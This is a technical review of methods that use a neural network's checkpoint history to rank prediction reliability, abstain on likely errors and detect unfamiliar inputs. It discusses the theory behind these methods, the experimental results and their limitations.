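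"Simple" can mean several things, though. Spectral bias is the tendency to learn smooth, low-frequency functions before rapidly varying ones, and *Position* stresses that it does not follow from the order in which networks learn statistics. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists other definitions that are not equivalent. *Position* also raises the possibility that networks just learn frequent patterns first, and that these happen to be simple in natural data. If so, an early, stable prediction would mean that common patterns were enough to classify the input, and a late change would mean that a rarer pattern had outweighed them.

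The patterns a network uses also depend on how much data it has. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest combined description of a rule and of the data given that rule. A complicated rule takes longer to describe, so it shortens the total only if it saves more than that on the data. With few examples, a crude shortcut such as background colour can give the shortest total. Networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark moved from simple to complex features in the predicted order as the training set grew. This shift happened across dataset sizes rather than epochs, but it suggests that the same photograph could have a different trajectory if the network trained on ten times as much data.

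Sometimes a network never learns to use the complex features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Randomising all the complex features in the test inputs left the AUROC at 1.00, but randomising only the simple one reduced it to about 0.5, which is chance. The networks had ignored everything except the simple feature. If that feature points to the wrong class for a new input, more training on the same data will not correct the prediction.

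### Late checkpoints as samples of plausible models

Many settings of the parameters fit the same training data about equally well. In Bayesian statistics, each setting has a probability given the data, and these probabilities form the posterior distribution. If we could draw networks from the posterior and give each of them a new input, the variance of their outputs, called the predictive variance, would measure how much the data leave the answer open. Rabanser proposes that the checkpoints of one run can stand in for these draws:

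variance of fₜ(x) over checkpoints ≈ variance of f_θ(x) over the posterior

The idea builds on Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. With a constant learning rate, stochastic gradient descent first approaches a minimum of the loss and then bounces around near it, because every batch gives a slightly different gradient. Take a single parameter, with a loss of ½aθ² near the minimum, gradient noise of variance b² per example, batches of size M and n training examples. Then

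variance of the parameter during training = ηb² / (2Ma)

variance of the parameter under the posterior = 1 / (na)

The two are equal if η = 2M/(nb²). For 50,000 images, batches of 100 and b² = 1, the learning rate would have to be 0.004. At 0.1, the parameter's variance would be 25 times too large.

Mandt and colleagues make four assumptions: the gradient noise is Gaussian, it has the same covariance throughout the region, the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and the loss is a quadratic bowl with no flat directions. They exclude the early phase of training, when these assumptions often fail. They calculate that this kind of sampling yields at most one effectively independent sample per pass through the data. Fifty checkpoints from fifty epochs therefore provide fewer than fifty independent samples, because some come from the excluded early phase.

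Ordinary training breaks several of these conditions. Most schedules lower the learning rate, which shrinks the variance whether or not the answer has become more certain. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) points out that real gradient noise varies with direction and with position in parameter space. It also notes that neural network losses have many flat directions, and that training can get stuck along them where a Bayesian learner would not.

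*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how the parameters spread during training. It models the actual updates, with steps of finite size, assuming, based on measurements, that gradient noise is roughly proportional to the curvature of the loss. The variance of the parameters stabilizes in sharply curved directions but keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps in nearly flat ones. In those flat directions, the parameters therefore have no stable distribution to sample from. Experiments on image and language models showed the same difference between sharp and flat directions.

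Under that noise assumption, b² is proportional to a, so the curvature cancels out of the formula of Mandt and colleagues for the variance during training. The posterior variance, however, is proportional to 1/a. If one direction is 100 times flatter than another, its posterior variance is 100 times larger, but training spreads the parameters equally along both. The checkpoints therefore show too little uncertainty in the flatter direction relative to the other, even where a stable spread exists.

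*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) is more favourable to the sampling account. It models late training as diffusion through a porous material in which some regions are hard to reach. Under assumptions that include large batches and a locally steady state, the parameters follow a tempered posterior (one whose probabilities are flattened or sharpened) that also reflects how easily training can reach each region. This supports a connection with the posterior near one solution, but doesn't justify treating checkpoints as unbiased samples from all plausible models.

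Lee and colleagues calculated how outputs are distributed across separately trained, infinitely wide networks. They found that when all layers are trained, even this distribution is generally not the posterior of any probabilistic model. But detection only requires ranking inputs, and checkpoint variance could do that without matching the posterior variance.

Rabanser argues that disagreement between checkpoints also reflects ambiguity in the data. This is plausible if disagreement is measured by predicted classes, but it does not follow from the variance formula. If all plausible models give an image probabilities of 0.50 for cat and 0.50 for dog, the predictive variance is zero. In practice the probabilities vary slightly between checkpoints, and that may be enough to flip the predicted class. A count of class changes can therefore be high for an ambiguous image even if its probabilities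 hardly change.

### One region or several

A basin is a region of low loss surrounded by higher loss. Rabanser first describes gradient noise as exploring several basins, but later says that the checkpoints of one run are samples from a single basin. The later description fits the evidence better.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared checkpoints from single training runs with networks trained from different random starts. They used three networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and ran some of the experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each pair of networks, they measured the share of images on which the predicted classes differed. Checkpoints from one run made largely similar predictions, while separately trained networks disagreed much more, despite similar accuracy. They also altered a trained network's parameters in four ways,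 and the resulting networks' predictions stayed close to those of the original run. The contrast with separate training was greater for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

A training run seems to settle into a basin early. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) cites a finding by Frankle and colleagues that if a network is copied after some point early in training and the copies continue with different batch orders, their final parameters are connected by a straight line along which the loss stays low. Networks with different starting parameters reliably reach different basins.

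Checkpoints from a run that stays in one basin can measure only part of the predictive variance, because the total is the average variance within the basins plus the variance between their means. Suppose that networks in one basin give an image a dog probability of 0.9 on average, networks in another, equally plausible basin give it 0.1, and the standard deviation within each is 0.05. The variance within a basin is 0.0025 and the variance between the basins is 0.16. Checkpoints from a single run would capture about 1.5% of the total, so the image would look like a safe case. Ensembles of separately trained networks can also capture the variance between basins.

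### Could the network have trained on this input?

The remaining explanation starts from work on forging by Thudi and colleagues, who showed that training on different datasets can produce the same sequence of checkpoints. A network's checkpoints could therefore have come from many training sets besides the real one. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the network probably classifies the examples in those other sets correctly too, a hypothesis they summarise as "optimized = correct (often)".

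Forging can show that an input might have been in the training set, by finding a batch that contains it and reproduces one of the original updates. If the search fails, however, that proves nothing. Rabanser and colleagues therefore look for a condition that most training examples meet. Let aₜ be 1 if checkpoint t disagrees with the final prediction for an input and 0 if it agrees, and let eₜ and vₜ be the mean and variance of aₜ over the training set. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean, gives

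share of training examples with the same disagreements as x ≤ vₜ / (aₜ − eₜ)²

This limit holds for every checkpoint where aₜ differs from eₜ, so the smallest of these limits is also valid. Disagreements become rarer as training goes on, so the smallest limit usually comes from the last disagreement, which is the argument for treating late disagreements as more suspicious than early ones.

However, the lemma in both versions of the work states the result as a limit on the probability that x is in the training set, which the proof doesn't support. The proof only limits how often training examples show a pattern. The probability that an input with this pattern was a training example also depends on how often other inputs show it.

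In a pool of 1,000 training images and 1,000 new ones, a checkpoint might disagree with the final network on 10 of the training images, or 1%. The Chebyshev limit would then be 0.0099/0.99², or 1.01%. If the checkpoint also disagrees on 200 of the new images, training images make up 10 of the 210 disagreements, or 4.8%. If it disagrees on only one new image, they make up 10 of 11, or 91%. Both shares are far above the supposed limit.

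Chebyshev's inequality is also unnecessary for a single checkpoint, because the exact share of disagreements is eₜ. Since aₜ is either 0 or 1, its variance is eₜ(1 − eₜ), and the inequality gives a higher limit of eₜ/(1 − eₜ). Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may be loose and that meeting it doesn't prove an input was in the training set.

A system in use needs a different probability, the chance that a prediction is wrong given its pattern of disagreements. The forging argument gives a reason to expect errors to be more likely after late disagreements, but only experiments can show how much more likely.

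### When the signal should fail

Trajectories can't help if the saved checkpoints barely differ. In the first example, if someone saves checkpoints only after t = 200, the predictions for B and C are negative at every checkpoint, and B's sign change is lost. On the sampling account, checkpoints that are too close together give too low an estimate of the predictive variance. On the forging account, the checkpoints all agree on nearly every input, whether the prediction is right or wrong. Rabanser warns that this can happen with very large networks or aggressive learning-rate schedules, and suggests saving more checkpoints, retraining with the data in a different order or adding a few separately trained networks.

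Changes in the learning rate can move a disagreement or create one. In the mode formula, progress depends on the learning rate multiplied by time. If the rate falls from 1 to 0.1 at t = 100, the prediction for B changes sign at about t = 199 instead of 110. If training stops at t = 150, the sign never changes, and B ends up in the positive class. A score that depends on the epoch number would count the change at t = 199 as later than the one at t = 110, although the network has made the same progress in both cases.

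Some schedules instead raise the learning rate repeatedly to push the network into new basins. The checkpoints then cover more of the plausible models, but the predicted class of many inputs may change at each jump just because the learning rate rose. The forging account suggests partly correcting for this by comparing an input's disagreements with the training examples' average at the same checkpoint, since those examples went through the same jumps.

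If the training data change over time, early checkpoints reflect a different task. In the mode formula, new labels change the final contributions, so a prediction can flip because the right answer has changed. There is also no longer a single posterior for the sampling account, or a single training set for the forging account to average over. Rabanser recommends fixing the data order or mixing old examples back in, so that these changes aren't mistaken for uncertainty.

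None of the three accounts offers a way to catch an error that the network makes early and keeps. Suppose the true class of input C is positive. C's only contribution comes from the fast mode, so its prediction is wrong from the start and never changes. An input D with contributions of −0.5 and +0.3 also ends at −0.2 without changing sign, but its output moves towards zero from −0.47 at t = 10. A measure that uses the full output could therefore pick up a warning for D that isn't visible in the predicted class, but there is no such warning for C.

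Separately trained networks may not help with these errors either, because they share the same simplicity bias. That bias is probably why nearly all of Baldock and colleagues' networks classified some birds against a blue sky as aeroplanes.

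## Can a trajectory show that the final prediction is wrong?

If wrong predictions tend to settle later than right ones, a system can use a new input's trajectory to decide whether to answer or abstain. Some methods use the probability that each checkpoint gives to the final prediction, while others use only whether the checkpoint predicts the same class. Both use the checkpoints to rank final predictions from most to least reliable, without changing them.

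### Confidence from earlier snapshots

The finished network usually predicts classes better than any of its checkpoints, but its softmax values are not always the best guide to which predictions are right. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv showed this in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) by training a network on CIFAR-100 for 250 epochs and checking how well each checkpoint's softmax values ranked held-out images.

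They measure the quality of a ranking by its excess area under the risk-coverage curve, or E-AURC. They sort the images by confidence and find the error rate on the most confident one, the two most confident, and so on up to the whole set. They then average these error rates and subtract the lowest average any order could give, so a perfect ranking has an E-AURC of zero. If a network gets one of four images wrong, and that image ranks second in confidence, the error rates are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, with an average of 0.27. If the wrong image came last, the average would be 0.06, so the E-AURC is 0.21.

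For the 5,000 least confident images, the ranking improved until the end of training. For the 5,000 most confident ones, it was best around epoch 130, and the final network's ranking was among the worst of all the snapshots. Geifman and colleagues explain this as something like overfitting. The network classifies the easiest images correctly by about epoch 25. Later updates mostly reduce the loss on images where it is still high, and in doing so they disturb the probabilities of the easy ones.

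Their first remedy, pointwise early stopping, uses different snapshots for different inputs. It needs labelled images that the network did not train on.

1. Sort the labelled images by the final network's confidence and take the least confident third.
2. Find the snapshot that best ranks this third, meaning the one whose probabilities for the final predictions give the lowest E-AURC.
3. Save that snapshot, along with the highest confidence it gives to any image in the group, which becomes the group's upper limit.
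4. Remove these images, use the chosen snapshot to pick the least confident of the rest, and repeat until no images are left.

A new input belongs to the first group whose snapshot gives it a confidence at or below the group's limit. Its score is the group's number plus that confidence, so an input in group 1 with confidence 0.83 scores 1.83 and ranks above everything in group 0.

The search takes a lot of computation, because every labelled image has to go through every snapshot. With 7,000 images and 250 snapshots, that is 1.75 million predictions. If the underlying score takes 100 predictions per image, as it does in one popular method, the total is 175 million.

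Averaged early stopping is a cheaper approximation that needs no labels. It takes k evenly spaced snapshots from the last 60% of training and averages the probabilities they give to the final prediction ŷ:

score(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ pᵢ(ŷ)

This average is the "confidence" of dataset cartography, except that it uses the final prediction instead of the true label and leaves out the early epochs. For the image in the eight-epoch table, the average over epochs 3 to 8 is 0.66, compared with 0.95 from the final network alone.

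The table shows how much each method lowered the E-AURC. The methods start from the final network's softmax values in the first two columns of results, and from an ensemble of separately trained networks in the last. Averaged early stopping used 30 snapshots.

| Dataset | Pointwise | Averaged | Averaged, on an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.2% | 21.7% | 11.5% |
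| SVHN | 9.4% | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet | 2.3% | 3.6% | 2.3% |

On CIFAR-100, averaging lowered the E-AURC from 0.051 to 0.040. Even a perfect ranking would have an average error rate of 4.8%, so the error rate averaged over all coverages fell from about 9.9% to 8.8%. The gain on ImageNet, the hardest of the four datasets, was small.

Geifman and colleagues tested averaging in 42 comparisons with four underlying scores, and it improved the score in 39. The three exceptions all used only ten snapshots. Averaging helped most with a score based on distances to similar training images. On CIFAR-10, that score was very poor without averaging (0.035) but about as good as the others when averaged over 30 snapshots (0.0047).

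As with Knowledge Fusion, the gain could come from averaging alone, so it doesn't prove that early snapshots contain better information about easy inputs. The pointwise method is better evidence for that, because it uses a single snapshot for each group and still produced similar gains on images not used to choose the snapshots.

### Weighting disagreements by when they happen

*Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) uses only the predicted classes, not the probabilities. Rabanser describes the method and its tests at greater length. For an input x and T checkpoints, the method works as follows.

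1. Record the class that each checkpoint predicts.
2. Set aₜ = 1 if checkpoint t disagrees with the final prediction, and aₜ = 0 if it agrees.
3. Give checkpoint t the weight vₜ = (t/T)ᵏ, where k is zero or more.
4. Add up the weighted disagreements: g(x) = Σₜ vₜaₜ.
5. Answer with the final prediction if g(x) is at or below a threshold τ, and abstain otherwise.

Suppose T = 10 and k = 2. An input with disagreements at checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 scores 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14. One with disagreements at checkpoints 3, 7 and 9 scores 0.09 + 0.49 + 0.81 = 1.39. With a threshold of 1, the system would answer the first and abstain on the second. If k were 0, both would score 3, because every disagreement would count equally. The image in the eight-epoch table has disagreements at epochs 1, 3 and 6, so it scores 46/64, or 0.72.

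If hard inputs settle late, late disagreements should accompany errors, so they get more weight. A simpler rule would use only the last disagreement, but its timing varies a lot between training runs. That rule would also score an input with a single disagreement at checkpoint 9 the same as one with disagreements at 3, 7 and 9, whereas the weighted sum gives them 0.81 and 1.39. Rabanser found that the weighted sum consistently ranked predictions better than the simpler rule.

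The forging argument implies weighting each disagreement by the inverse of its variance over the training set. The power of t/T is a convenient substitute that requires no variance estimate. Rabanser reports that values of k from 1 to 3 work best and that the exact choice matters little, but the main experiments use 2 for the CIFAR datasets, 3 for Food101 and 5 for StanfordCars.

Counting classes discards the probabilities, so a checkpoint that gives the final prediction 0.49 and another class 0.51 counts as much as one that gives them 0.05 and 0.95. Rabanser argues that a change of class is still the most direct sign of a possible error, and that continuous measures are noisier. In tests, counting classes did better than several alternatives, including the number of changes between consecutive checkpoints, the weighted variance of the highest probability, and a label-free version of Swayamdipta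 and colleagues' variability. But the tests left out averaged early stopping, the closest earlier method. It measures how high the final prediction's probability was during training, not how much it varied, so the poor results for variance don't show that counting classes is better than averaged early stopping.

A small experiment shows when the count has an advantage over softmax values. Rabanser trained a linear classifier to separate two clouds of 1,000 points each and moved the clouds closer together. When they overlapped completely, no classifier could do better than guessing, but the trained classifier still gave high probabilities over much of the plane. Its boundary between the classes kept shifting during training, so many points had high disagreement scores. When the clouds were far apart, both scores worked well.

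### How many errors it finds

The main experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food101 (photographs of 101 kinds of food) and StanfordCars (photographs of car models). Rabanser saved a checkpoint every 50 batches, or about 1,600 for each CIFAR dataset. He compared the score with three others.

The first is the final network's highest softmax probability. The second comes from self-adaptive training, which keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image and uses the images with uncertain averages to teach the network an extra "abstain" class. The version in these tests also has a term that encourages confident predictions, and it ranks inputs by softmax probability. The third is a deep ensemble of ten networks trained separately from different starting parameters. It averages their probabilities for each class and uses the highest average as its score.

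These methods also affect accuracy at full coverage, when the system answers every image, so Rabanser stopped training early where necessary to make this accuracy equal for all of them. The table therefore compares only how well the methods rank predictions. It shows the percentage accuracy on the images the system answers, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Coverage | Softmax | Self-adaptive | Disagreement | Ensemble | Ensemble + disagreement |
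|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| | 90% | 96.4 | 96.3 | 96.5 | 96.8 | 96.7 |
| | 70% | 98.6 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| | 50% | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 75.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| | 90% | 78.2 | 78.9 | 80.4 | 80.2 | 81.1 |
| | 70% | 86.4 | 87.2 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| | 50% | 92.9 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.9 |
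| Food101 | 100% | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| | 90% | 85.3 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 86.2 | 86.7 |
| | 70% | 92.1 | 92.8 | 93.7 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| | 50% | 97.3 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| StanfordCars | 100% | 77.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| | 90% | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| | 70% | 90.8 | 92.2 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 93.4 |
| | 50% | 95.3 | 96.9 | 97.0 | 96.4 | 97.1 |

A difference of two percentage points can mean many more caught errors. Out of 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, the network gets 249 wrong. At 90% coverage, the system abstains on 100 images and answers 900. With softmax values, 21.8% of the answers are wrong, or about 196, so the 100 rejected images include 53 errors. With the disagreement score, 176 answers are wrong, so the rejected images include 73 errors. On CIFAR-10, the rejected images include about 39 errors with softmax values and 40 with the disagreement score,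 so the trajectory adds almost nothing at that coverage.

In most rows, the disagreement score's accuracy is within one percentage point of the ensemble's. The disagreement score does better on StanfordCars at 70% and 50% coverage, while the ensemble does better on Food101 at 90% and 70%. To combine the two, Rabanser computes the disagreement score within each of the ten training runs and averages the ten scores. The combination improves on the ensemble's accuracy by 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 at 90% coverage and 1.0 on Food101 at 80%, but by much less in many other cases. We would expect some gain if checkpoints capture uncertainty within one basin and separately trained networks also capture differences between basins.

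Equalising the accuracies makes the comparison of rankings fair, but it removes an ensemble's other main benefit, which is that it usually predicts classes more accurately. In separate tests on CIFAR-100, the average error rate over all coverages was 18.1% with softmax values, 17.4% with the disagreement score and 15.9% with the ensemble. The AUROCs for telling wrong predictions from right ones were closer, at 0.865, 0.872 and 0.880 respectively. On SVHN, the disagreement score had the highest AUROC, 0.932, compared with 0.912 for the ensemble and 0.895 for softmax values. On German traffic signs, all three had an AUROC of 0.986.

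Rabanser also reports results for a larger network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-100, but these shouldn't count as independent confirmation. At each coverage from 90% down to 30%, the accuracy of all five methods differs from their ResNet-18 accuracy by the same amount. At 90%, for example, each is exactly 1.0 points higher. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, and Rabanser doesn't explain it. Rabanser and Geifman et al. each tested their own methods, so results from other groups would be especially useful.

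### What it costs

Training an ensemble of ten networks takes ten runs. The disagreement score needs only one, and it also works for a network that is already trained if its checkpoints were saved. However, it requires storing the checkpoints and running each new input through them.

| Method | Training runs | Stored networks | Predictions per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax or self-adaptive training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
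| Ensemble of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Disagreement, 10 checkpoints | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Disagreement, 50 checkpoints | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Disagreement, 1,600 checkpoints | 1 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Ensemble of 10 + disagreement, 50 checkpoints each | 10 | 500 | 500 |

Rabanser therefore tested smaller numbers of checkpoints. Ten checkpoints were enough for strong results when the system abstained on at most 30% to 50% of inputs. Between 25 and 50 checkpoints gave good results at all coverage levels. Using more brought diminishing gains, mostly at low coverage.

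Ties probably explain why low coverage needs more checkpoints. Suppose all ten checkpoints agree on 60% of the inputs. These inputs all score zero, so the system can reject the other 40%, but it can't tell which 20% are the safest. Adding checkpoints, particularly early ones, reveals brief disagreements that separate some of the tied inputs.

Rabanser describes the method as competitive with an ensemble when it uses about as many checkpoints as the ensemble has networks. That holds for high coverage. But Rabanser lists 1,600 checkpoints as the setting for the CIFAR experiments, and using them all would take 160 times as many predictions per input as an ensemble of ten networks. Even with 50 checkpoints, each input takes 40 more predictions than with that ensemble, so a service that handles millions of inputs a day might eventually use more computation than it saved by training one network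 instead of ten.

Ensembles have a further disadvantage under differentially private training. Training ten networks on the same records reveals more about those records than training one, so each network needs more noise to keep the overall privacy guarantee. The disagreement score needs no extra noise if the private training method already protects the whole sequence of checkpoints. Rabanser found that the score remained robust under private training, while many other methods got worse.

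### Using checkpoints to change the prediction

Snapshot ensembles, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2017, use checkpoints to improve the prediction itself. As Geifman and colleagues describe the method, the training procedure lowers the learning rate until the network converges, saves a snapshot, and raises the rate again to start the next cycle. Five cycles produce five usable networks from one training run, and the ensemble predicts the class with the highest average probability across them.

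For example, suppose that three successive snapshots give an image "dog" probabilities of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.45, with the rest going to "cat". The average is 0.60, so the ensemble predicts "dog", even though the last snapshot predicts "cat". Averaged early stopping would keep the last snapshot's answer and give it a confidence of 0.40.

The members of a snapshot ensemble are meant to improve accuracy, so each has to classify well on its own. Averaged early stopping doesn't require this, and by design it includes snapshots from before convergence. Geifman and colleagues stress this difference because the two methods look similar, since both average outputs from one training run. Knowledge Fusion falls between the two. It changes the prediction, as a snapshot ensemble does, but its checkpoints come from an ordinary training run and are selected by how much the network later forgot.

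A system can also combine both ideas, using an ensemble to choose the class and a disagreement score to decide when to abstain. The threshold then has to be set again, because the ensemble makes different errors than the last snapshot does.

### Predicting a number instead of a class

In regression, a network predicts a number, such as a house price. Two checkpoints almost never give exactly the same number, so Rabanser replaces the yes-or-no disagreement with the distance from the final prediction:

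aₜ = |fₜ(x) − f_T(x)|

The weights and the sum stay the same. Suppose five checkpoints predict prices of 250, 340, 290, 305 and 300 thousand dollars for a house. The distances from the final prediction are 50, 40, 10, 5 and 0. With k = 2, the weights are 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 and 1, so the score is 2.0 + 6.4 + 3.6 + 3.2 = 15.2 thousand dollars. For a forecast of several future values, the method computes this score for each value and adds up the scores.

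The score has the same units as the prediction, so inputs with large predicted values may score high just because those values are large. A gap of $15,000 matters much more for a house worth $100,000 than for one worth $2 million, but the formula gives both the same score.

Rabanser tested the method on 20,640 records of California housing, 1,030 of concrete strength and 546 of toxicity to fish, using a small network trained for 200 epochs. The competing scores included the variance across an ensemble and the spread predicted by a network trained to output a normal distribution. The predicted spread was of little use. The disagreement score did about as well as the ensemble overall and better at low coverage. The results were similar on forecasting data, including the M4 competition collection.

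The low-coverage results for the smallest dataset, fish toxicity, deserve caution because they depend on few records. A fifth of the 546 records are used for testing, which leaves 109, and only 11 of those are accepted at 10% coverage. R², the quality measure Rabanser uses, is also hard to compare across coverages. It divides the squared error by the variation in the true values of the accepted inputs, then subtracts the result from one. If a method accepts inputs whose true values are all similar, R² can fall even though the method's errors are small.

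These experiments also help narrow down why trajectories are informative. The regression networks used the whole training set for every update, so their gradients had no noise from random batches. Such noise therefore can't explain the result by making checkpoints behave like samples of plausible models, but the result could still arise because training fits different patterns at different speeds.

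### Stable errors and unstable correct answers

In 2022, Rabanser and colleagues named two ways the approach can fail. The checkpoints' predictions may settle on the wrong class, or the final prediction may be right even though the predictions never settled.

The accuracies at low coverage give some idea of how often stable errors occur. On CIFAR-10, the disagreement score reached 100.0% accuracy at 20% coverage, so practically none of the most stable fifth of predictions were wrong. On StanfordCars, its accuracy was 98.2% at 30% coverage, 98.6% at 20% and 98.5% at 10%, so about 1.5% of even the most stable tenth of predictions were still wrong. The ensemble reached 99.5% at 10% coverage, which suggests that separately trained networks disagreed about some errors that a single run had made consistently.

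Unstable correct answers are much more common. In the CIFAR-100 example with 1,000 images, 27 of the 100 predictions rejected at 90% coverage are right, as are about 74 of the 200 rejected at 80% coverage. Rejecting some correct predictions is unavoidable when a network is accurate. On CIFAR-10, only 71 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, so rejecting 100 of them for 90% coverage means rejecting at least 29 correct ones, even with a perfect score.

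When a correct answer is unstable, someone spends time checking it unnecessarily. A stable error reaches the user with the lowest, and therefore best, possible score, so nobody has a reason to check it if the system treats a low score as proof of correctness.

### From a ranking to a probability of error

The scores of 1.39 and 0.14 are not probabilities. The size of g depends on k and on the number of checkpoints. With k = 2, the highest possible score is 2.85 with ten checkpoints and about 33 with a hundred, so a threshold chosen for one setting won't work for the other.

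Many decisions require the probability that a prediction is wrong. Suppose that a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of 0.2, perhaps because an expert then has to look at the image. Answering is worthwhile if the chance of an error is below 20%. This is an example of Chow's rule, which dates from 1957. Applying it requires knowing how often predictions with a given score are wrong.

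Rabanser suggests isotonic regression, which fits a step function to labelled data so that the estimated error rate never falls as the score rises. If the model misclassifies 30 of 100 labelled images with scores near 1.39, a new image with that score gets an error probability of 0.30, and the system should abstain. Geifman and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve instead. After they calibrated both scores on CIFAR-100, averaged early stopping still had a lower Brier score than the final softmax value (0.137 versus 0.178). The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error), so lower is better.

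However, calibration can't fix a bad ranking. Both kinds of curve assign the same probability to inputs with the same score, so a stable but wrong prediction gets the same low error probability as the many stable, correct ones.

In the main experiments, Rabanser set the thresholds on the labelled test images themselves, which is common in this field but impossible for a system in use. As a check, Rabanser chose thresholds on one half of the test set, measured accuracy on the other, and found no detectable difference. The two halves came from the same source, so their scores and error rates were alike. Images from a different source may have a much higher error rate at the same score, in which case neither the threshold nor the calibration curve would be valid.

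## Can a trajectory show that an input is unlike the training data?

A system that abstains on likely errors also needs to detect unusual inputs. Researchers have used training history for this in three ways: comparing the trajectories of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, turning a new input's trajectory into a detection score, and looking for the checkpoint whose outputs best reveal outliers. The evidence for these methods is more limited than the evidence for catching errors. An unstable prediction is also ambiguous, since the input may be foreign (belonging to none of the classes) or only difficult.

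### Unfamiliar text on a data map

In *Understanding Out-of-distribution*, Adila and Kang (2021) drew cartography's data maps for test examples. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from speech, fiction and government reports. They used held-out MNLI pairs as normal data and pairs from another collection, WNLI, as out-of-distribution data. Each WNLI premise contains an ambiguous pronoun, which the hypothesis replaces with a possible referent.

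After each epoch, Adila and Kang computed the mean and spread of the true label's probability so far. They expected most of the normal test pairs to move to the easy region of the map and most of the WNLI pairs to stay in the hard region. They also measured word overlap, to see whether the network was using a shortcut:

overlap = (hypothesis words that also appear in the premise) / (all hypothesis words)

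Networks often learn that high word overlap between a premise and a hypothesis means "entailed". The hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". The overlap is 1 in both pairs, so the shortcut labels the first correctly and the second incorrectly.

Among the training pairs, those that contradicted the shortcut stayed in the hard region or moved to the ambiguous one. In WNLI, the pairs that supported the shortcut stayed in the hard region instead. Adila and Kang also looked only at pairs whose correct answer was "entailed". For these pairs, the correlation between overlap and the true label's mean probability kept rising over the epochs for WNLI and was far higher than for MNLI. They take this as a sign that the network relies more on overlap when the text is unfamiliar.

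These two findings seem to conflict, because a network that relied heavily on overlap should answer "entailed" for the supporting pairs and get them right. Both can hold if the true label's probability is low throughout but rises slightly with overlap. For example, if the true label gets a probability of 0.10 at an overlap of 0.8 and 0.25 at an overlap of 0.95, the correlation is positive even though the network is wrong both times.

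Adila and Kang call their evidence preliminary. They warn that an unmeasured factor could explain the correlation and that their datasets may be too similar. They also used the same random seed for every run. The maps also can't serve as a detector, because placing an input on one requires its true label. WNLI pairs have one of the network's labels, but a meerkat shown to a classifier of apes and bears has no correct label, so its position on the map is undefined.

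### Scoring a new input by its history

The disagreement score adds up the times a network's predictions for a new input during training differ from its final prediction, giving more weight to late disagreements. It doesn't require the input's label. Rabanser tested it on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using test images from those datasets as normal data and SVHN's house numbers as outliers. The two groups had different score distributions, and a threshold on the score could separate them.

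Rabanser calls this preliminary evidence too, and points out that outliers are less well defined than wrong predictions because an input can be unusual to different degrees. House numbers are also quite different from photographs of animals and vehicles, and *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes SVHN as relatively far from the CIFAR datasets. In its experiments, classifiers trained to tell CIFAR images from SVHN images did so perfectly, but were inconsistent at detecting other kinds of outliers. A good result on SVHN is therefore weak evidence that a method would detect, say, a fox shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10, which includes cats and dogs but not foxes.

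Another score, variance of gradients, measures how much the network's sensitivity to each pixel changes during training. It comes from *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients* (Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker, 2020). At each checkpoint, the method computes how much the logit of one class would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. It then takes the variance over the checkpoints and averages over the N pixels:

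VoG(x) = (1/N) Σₚ Varₜ [∂s_c / ∂xₚ at checkpoint t]

Here s_c is the logit of class c, and xₚ is the value of pixel p. If c is the predicted class, the score can be computed without a label. If the derivative for one pixel is 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 at four checkpoints, its variance is 0.0425. If the derivative alternates between 0.30 and 0.35 instead, the variance is about 0.0006. The score can therefore change even if the predicted class never does. It takes more compute than counting disagreements, because it requires computing a gradient as well as a prediction at each checkpoint.

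Agarwal and colleagues tested the score on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits, using LeNet, a small early image classifier. The AUROC was 0.854 ± 0.103, higher than for most of the nine other methods they tried, though the spread is wide. The corruptions change how a digit looks but not which digit it is, so the test shows that the score can detect a change in appearance. It does not show whether the score can detect an object from an unknown class.

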